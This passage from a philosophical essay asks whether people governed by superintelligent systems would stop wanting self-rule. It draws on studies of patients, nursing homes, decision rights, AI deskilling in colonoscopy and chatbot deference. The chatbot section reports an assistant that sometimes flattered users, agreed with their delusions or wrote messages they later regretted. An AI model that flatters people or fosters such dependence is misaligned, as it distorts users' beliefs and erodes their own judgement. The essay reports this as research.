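Menzel would also leave ratings of incurable conditions uncorrected. He argues that medical planning should be based on the value of life to the people who will actually live it, and nobody with an incurable condition will become a former patient. By the same reasoning, if served people have made their refusal to return to self-rule final, the opinions of imaginary people who did return should not count against theirs. Menzel's argument is good for judging how much served people value their lives, but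 it is less help in working out what they would conclude on reflection, because reflection often means asking what someone would think after an experience she will never have.

### Where illness is a poor model

Most patients remember being well, but people born into the served life have no memory of a different one, so they may have no wish left over from an earlier time. People born with a disability are a closer comparison, but they grow up among others who do not share it, whereas the whole served population lacks authorship.

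Other people cause some of the trouble that illness brings. In *Sensitivity to disgust, stigma, and adjustment to life with a colostomy*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2007) asked patients how sensitive they were to disgust and whether they felt stigmatized. They also studied whether disgust was connected with stigmatizing attitudes in people without a colostomy. Colostomy patients may want a cure partly to escape other people's reactions. Nobody would look down on people for being served by superintelligence, so we should not expect them to have a similar wish.

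Recovering from an illness also differs from returning to self-rule. A surgeon can reverse a patient's colostomy, and her bowel then works without practice. No one can regain authorship alone, however many months of life she would give up for it, and a people that regained it would have to learn to govern. Illness also usually leaves a patient's judgement intact. If Mill was right that abilities decline without use, being served could weaken the interest in public questions that a person would need to compare the two lives.

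One finding about illness may carry over fairly well. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) contacted 107 patients, some with permanent colostomies and others with colostomies that a surgeon could later reverse. The study followed patients for six months, starting a week after surgery. Those with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives over that time, while those who could hope for a reversal did not, even though their prospects were better.

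If served people responded in the same way, making their refusal final would make them more content without improving anything else about their lives. Keeping the offer open might leave them a little unsettled, which is a real disadvantage. But once the offer lapsed, nobody could return to self-rule, and the handover generation is already dead, so Mill's test would have no competent judges left.

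## Whether the wish to decide fades when others decide well

People served by superintelligence could hardly be content if they still badly wanted to direct humanity's future, so both readings assume that this wish faded while the systems decided well. Whether it would fade is partly an empirical question. Nobody can study this in a whole species, but researchers have studied people who gain or give up control over smaller things.

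The answer affects how much we can learn from the refusal. If people want control mainly as protection against bad decisions, the wish should fade under good care, much as people stop carrying umbrellas when they move to a desert. Its absence would then be no sign that anything had gone wrong. But if people normally keep wanting control even when others decide well, a whole population without the wish would be surprising, and we would have more reason to suspect that habit or lost ability had removed it.

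### Control in a nursing home

Nursing-home residents live somewhat like people served by a superintelligence, since others arrange their meals, medicine and schedules. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that residents were frail partly because they had so little to decide, and that some of this frailty might be reversible. They described their experiment in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

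The experiment took place in a home in Connecticut. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each floor a treatment. The administrator then held a meeting on each floor, stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves on one and the staff's responsibility for them on the other. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) recounts that the first group also received plants to look after and could decide where to meet guests and which activities to do. That group's psychological and physical health improved.

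Rodin and Langer went back eighteen months later. The residents with more control still had better nurses' ratings and health records, and fewer of them had died. The difference in deaths became the best-known result, but in 1978 they published a correction that weakened the statistical evidence for it.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Langer and Rodin assigned treatments to floors, not individual residents, so they were in effect comparing two floors. A better nurse or a bad winter virus on either floor could have produced some of the difference. The World Database of Happiness lists only 45 respondents for the original study and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. A later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, used a similar design with 14 residents in each group, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large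 effect.

Even if the benefits were real, they show that control was good for residents, not that residents wanted it. Some may have stopped caring about such decisions years earlier and still gained from making them again. A defender of the adaptation reading could say that people may be content without control but worse off for lacking it.

But the residents gained control over their own days, which people served by superintelligence already have. A defender of the served life could say that the systems leave people the kind of control that helped the residents. Nobody in the home took part in decisions for a whole society, so the experiment didn't test whether doing so would also have helped them.

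### Paying to keep a decision

A person might keep control of a decision because she expects to decide better than anyone else, or because she wants to be the one who decides. The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) tried to separate these motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

Participants played a game in pairs. One player, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to the other player, the agent. These choices affected what both players earned. Each principal stated the least effort she would require of the agent before handing over the decision. At exactly that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

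The economists then turned the two arrangements into lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities, in which nobody made a decision, and asked how much money each lottery was worth to her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she valued the lottery from keeping control at 100 and the lottery from delegating at 115. Because she had treated the two arrangements as equally good in the game, being in charge must have been worth 15 to her. A large majority of participants placed some value of this kind on being in charge.

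This is the best evidence that people's wish to decide would not disappear once somebody else decided better. But they might still stop deciding. With a premium of 15 per cent, the principal would keep control if the agent's decisions were 10 per cent better than hers, but hand it over if they were 30 per cent better. Superintelligent systems' decisions would presumably be better by much more than that. People served by such systems could therefore turn down control even if they wanted it as much as the participants did.

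This suggests a way to test whether the wish to decide has gone. The systems are far better than any assembly at decisions about dangerous technology, so people's refusal to take those decisions back reveals little about how much they want to make them. But the systems have almost no advantage in naming a new planet or choosing which of two equally good forests to plant, so people who still wanted to decide should be eager to take back decisions like these. If they left even these to the systems, the wish would seem to have nearly gone.

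The participants were dealing with strangers whose interests partly conflicted with theirs. Whoever made the decision also had power over the other player's earnings, so some of the premium may have been for power rather than independence. A short laboratory session also can't show whether the premium would shrink after someone else had decided well for years.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

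People may stop wanting to decide because they can no longer do it well. Mill thought that abilities decline when people don't use them, and researchers have started to check whether this happens to people who rely on AI.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. AI tools can mark suspicious spots live on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the tool was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

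The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from about three months before the tool arrived with 648 from about three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and they suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

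Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres as a substitute for adenomas, so the percentages in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

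| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors in Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish decline may have had other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Doctors may have been busier, or their patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, no more than they had found without it a few months earlier. If AI had merely weakened their unaided skill, we might expect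 the tool to make up for the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looked helpful in earlier trials partly because doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it.

The Norwegian study has the advantage that each doctor served as their own comparison and that the tool was eventually withdrawn. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A small decline is possible, but one as large as the Polish study's estimate, 0.69, looks unlikely. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to judge because they had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

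Both results could be right. The Polish doctors still had the tool on some days and may have paid less attention on days without it, without losing any ability, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. People who could take back some decisions from the systems but still had them to fall back on might likewise decide more carelessly than people who had only themselves to rely on.

Other studies of colonoscopy are more reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors'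 reasoning, found that only the Polish study provided direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI.

Similar worries arise outside medicine. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite research in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. In an essay-writing experiment, people who had used a language model still did worse when they later wrote without it. Margondai and colleagues call this evidence "convergent rather than conclusive", because several of the studies are preprints or show only correlations.

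The colonoscopy studies measured what doctors found, not whether they wanted to work without AI. A doctor whose skill had slipped might be keen to regain it, while one who was as good as ever might be happy to let the AI do the searching. So the studies bear on Mill's suggestion that ability declines, but not on his suggestion that interest declines with it.

### What chatbot users like and what they regret

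Asking a chatbot what to do about a marriage or a career comes closer to giving up authorship of one's life than delegating a search for polyps does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, an AI company where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. The third kind includes conversations in which people leave important personal decisions to the chatbot.

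Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In the worst cases, people asked for the exact words of a message to a partner, sent them and came back for the next instruction. Some said they could not think for themselves.

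In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers say this may reflect a weakness of short-term ratings, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

Some users later regretted what they had done. In about one in 5,500 of the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written, then came back saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. But the researchers often identified such cases by looking for regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

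People who had adopted distorted beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory, and acted on them mostly showed no regret. They also rated the conversations more highly than average. Their approval is a real example of the problem with the vampire's friends, because whatever misled them also made them pleased with the result. People served by superintelligence have true beliefs about their situation, so this particular doubt doesn't apply to their approval.

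It is hard to tell whether the users regretted letting someone else write for them or only regretted the results. "It wasn't me" sounds like a complaint that someone else had done what the user should have done. But many of these messages also led to quarrels or rejection, and people easily blame an adviser when things go badly. To find out, we would have to ask people whose borrowed messages had worked. If a woman had won back her husband with a letter written by a machine and still wished she had written it herself, then a good result would not have removed her wish to decide.

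Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell how many users regretted something and never told the chatbot, or whether the same people deferred more as the months went by. Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that people were becoming more willing to defer, or that different people were using the chatbot or rating it. The researchers also used another AI model to classify the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale.

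If people rate a chatbot more highly when it decides for them, a company that trains it on those ratings might make it do so more often. The researchers tested a model of the kind used in this training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much. So there is some reason to worry that AI systems will keep offering to decide for people, but little evidence yet that the usual training makes them do so.

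Two randomized trials of sustained AI use found no discernible lasting benefit to psychological health or well-being. In one of them, people readily followed personal advice from AI even though it did not make them better off. If people will defer to an adviser who does them no noticeable good, their willingness to defer is weak evidence that the adviser is deciding well.

### Asking for advice and letting the adviser act

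In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain how much they would leave to an AI adviser. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read replies to eight everyday dilemmas from three advisers designed around those values. One adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured, another argued from those values but recommended the opposite option, and a third matched them in both reasoning and recommendation. For example, the second adviser might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the money would help her children.

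When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the second adviser most often, 40 per cent of the time. They seem to have wanted more than to hear their own opinion repeated. Participants then said which adviser, if any, they would consult on new tasks, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. They refused all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when choosing one to consult and 38 per cent of the time when choosing one to act on its own.

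This suggests that people distinguish between getting help with a decision and handing it over, and that matching their values is not always enough to persuade them to delegate. Yet in 62 per cent of cases participants were willing to let an adviser act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers used a questionnaire to infer which option a person's values favoured, so the adviser meant to match that person's decision may sometimes have recommended something else. Participants also had no record of good results by which to judge an adviser. Some of those who refused might have changed their minds after ten years of excellent decisions.

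Served people could have kept the systems as consultants, as most participants in this study were willing to do, but they preferred to let the systems decide. If the participants' caution is typical, something in served people's experience or upbringing must have made them less cautious. On the transformation reading, long experience showed them that caution was unnecessary, while on the adaptation reading, they grew up without learning to be cautious.

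### Preference inversion

Margondai and colleagues offer a theory of how the wish to decide could disappear. Each time a person leaves a task to AI, she gains some convenience and loses a little practice, usually without noticing. Beyond a point they call the surrender threshold, taking the task back becomes much harder. She is less sure of her own judgement and finds uncertainty harder to bear. In extreme cases she comes to experience her dependence as a preference, a final state they call *preference inversion*.

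A person is in a state of preference inversion only if she prefers to go on delegating a task, can no longer do it to the required standard without help, and discounts or denies what she has lost. If she prefers to delegate but could still do the task, or knows exactly what she has given up, the researchers regard her choice as sensible delegation. For example, a manager who uses a spreadsheet but can still add up the figures herself is not in a state of preference inversion.

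Margondai and colleagues predict preference inversion but have not observed it, and they propose a test of the theory behind it. Researchers would follow people who use AI and similar people who don't, and regularly have both groups work without help. If the theory is right, each person who delegates should perform fairly well up to some point and then get much worse. A steady decline would count against the theory. Researchers would have to analyze each person separately, because the group average could fall smoothly even if each person declined suddenly at a different time.

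This test would show how people lose a skill, but it would not distinguish adaptation from learning. One person could discover that she is happier not governing and then lose the ability, as a musician may lose her technique after deciding to give up performing. Another could lose the ability first and then stop wanting to govern, and her skill might decline along the same curve.

The three conditions do not settle the matter for served people either. Served people clearly prefer to delegate, but whether they can govern depends on the standard. No human population could govern as well as the systems do, so present-day people would fail by that standard too. If the standard is how well human assemblies used to govern, served people would probably fail at first and might succeed with practice. Margondai and colleagues expect people who have lost a skill to relearn it faster than they first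 learned it, but people born after the handover would be learning to govern for the first time.

The third condition is the most difficult. Served people know that their ancestors governed themselves and that they could not do it as well now, but they deny that losing this ability matters. If this denial meets the condition, we have to know already that authorship is worth having, which is the same circularity as in Khader's definition. If it does not, well-informed served people are delegating sensibly, however they came to prefer it.

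The theory is more useful for separating ability from preference. If a town served by superintelligence gradually took over managing its own river and valley, regular checks could track both how well its people governed and how much they wanted to continue. If their interest grew as they became more capable, lost ability had probably been suppressing it. If they became good at governing but remained indifferent, we could rule out lost ability as the explanation.

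Some of this practice could continue indefinitely. Margondai and colleagues describe a medical system that shows its recommendation only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. In earlier experiments, people using designs that forced them to think in this way were less likely to accept wrong advice from AI, although they found the designs more effort to use and liked them less. Superintelligent systems could ask an assembly for its view before giving theirs. People might find this tiresome, but their complaints would not prove that they had no wish to decide, since many people who want to be fit dislike exercise.

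### Longer periods, better carers and larger decisions

Most of these studies lasted no more than a few years. The Norwegian trial ran from 2021 to 2025, and the nursing-home follow-up came after eighteen months, whereas the served people voted after a hundred and fifty years. The wish for authorship could also fade from one generation to the next. If each generation cared slightly less about control than their parents did, and each person kept the same attitude for life, a study that followed individuals would find no change.

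The carers in these studies were also flawed. The chatbot sometimes flattered people or agreed with their delusions, and agents in the economists' game had interests of their own. People who hold on to decisions under these conditions may be protecting themselves, and might stop once they had good reason to trust whoever decided for them. But some users handed decisions to the chatbot even though it had not earned that trust. If people can lose interest in deciding even when the care is poor, the same loss of interest in a humanity served by superintelligence would not by itself show that its care had been good.

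Nearly all the decisions in the experiments were also personal. A nursing-home resident who chose where to meet her guests got what she chose, but a voter in an assembly of millions almost never changes the result. People who want authorship for humanity must therefore want something besides personal influence, perhaps to belong to a people that makes its own choices. None of the experiments measured that wish. It might outlast the desire for personal influence, or it might fade sooner because it gives people so little in daily life.

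Finally, the participants mostly grew up in societies that teach people to value independence. Langer and Rodin's residents had run their own lives for decades before they entered the home, and the doctors had spent years training to make their own judgements. These results may therefore overestimate how long the wish to decide would last in people who never learned to value it. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing people who first used AI advisers as adults with people who have used them since childhood, but the second group is still very young.
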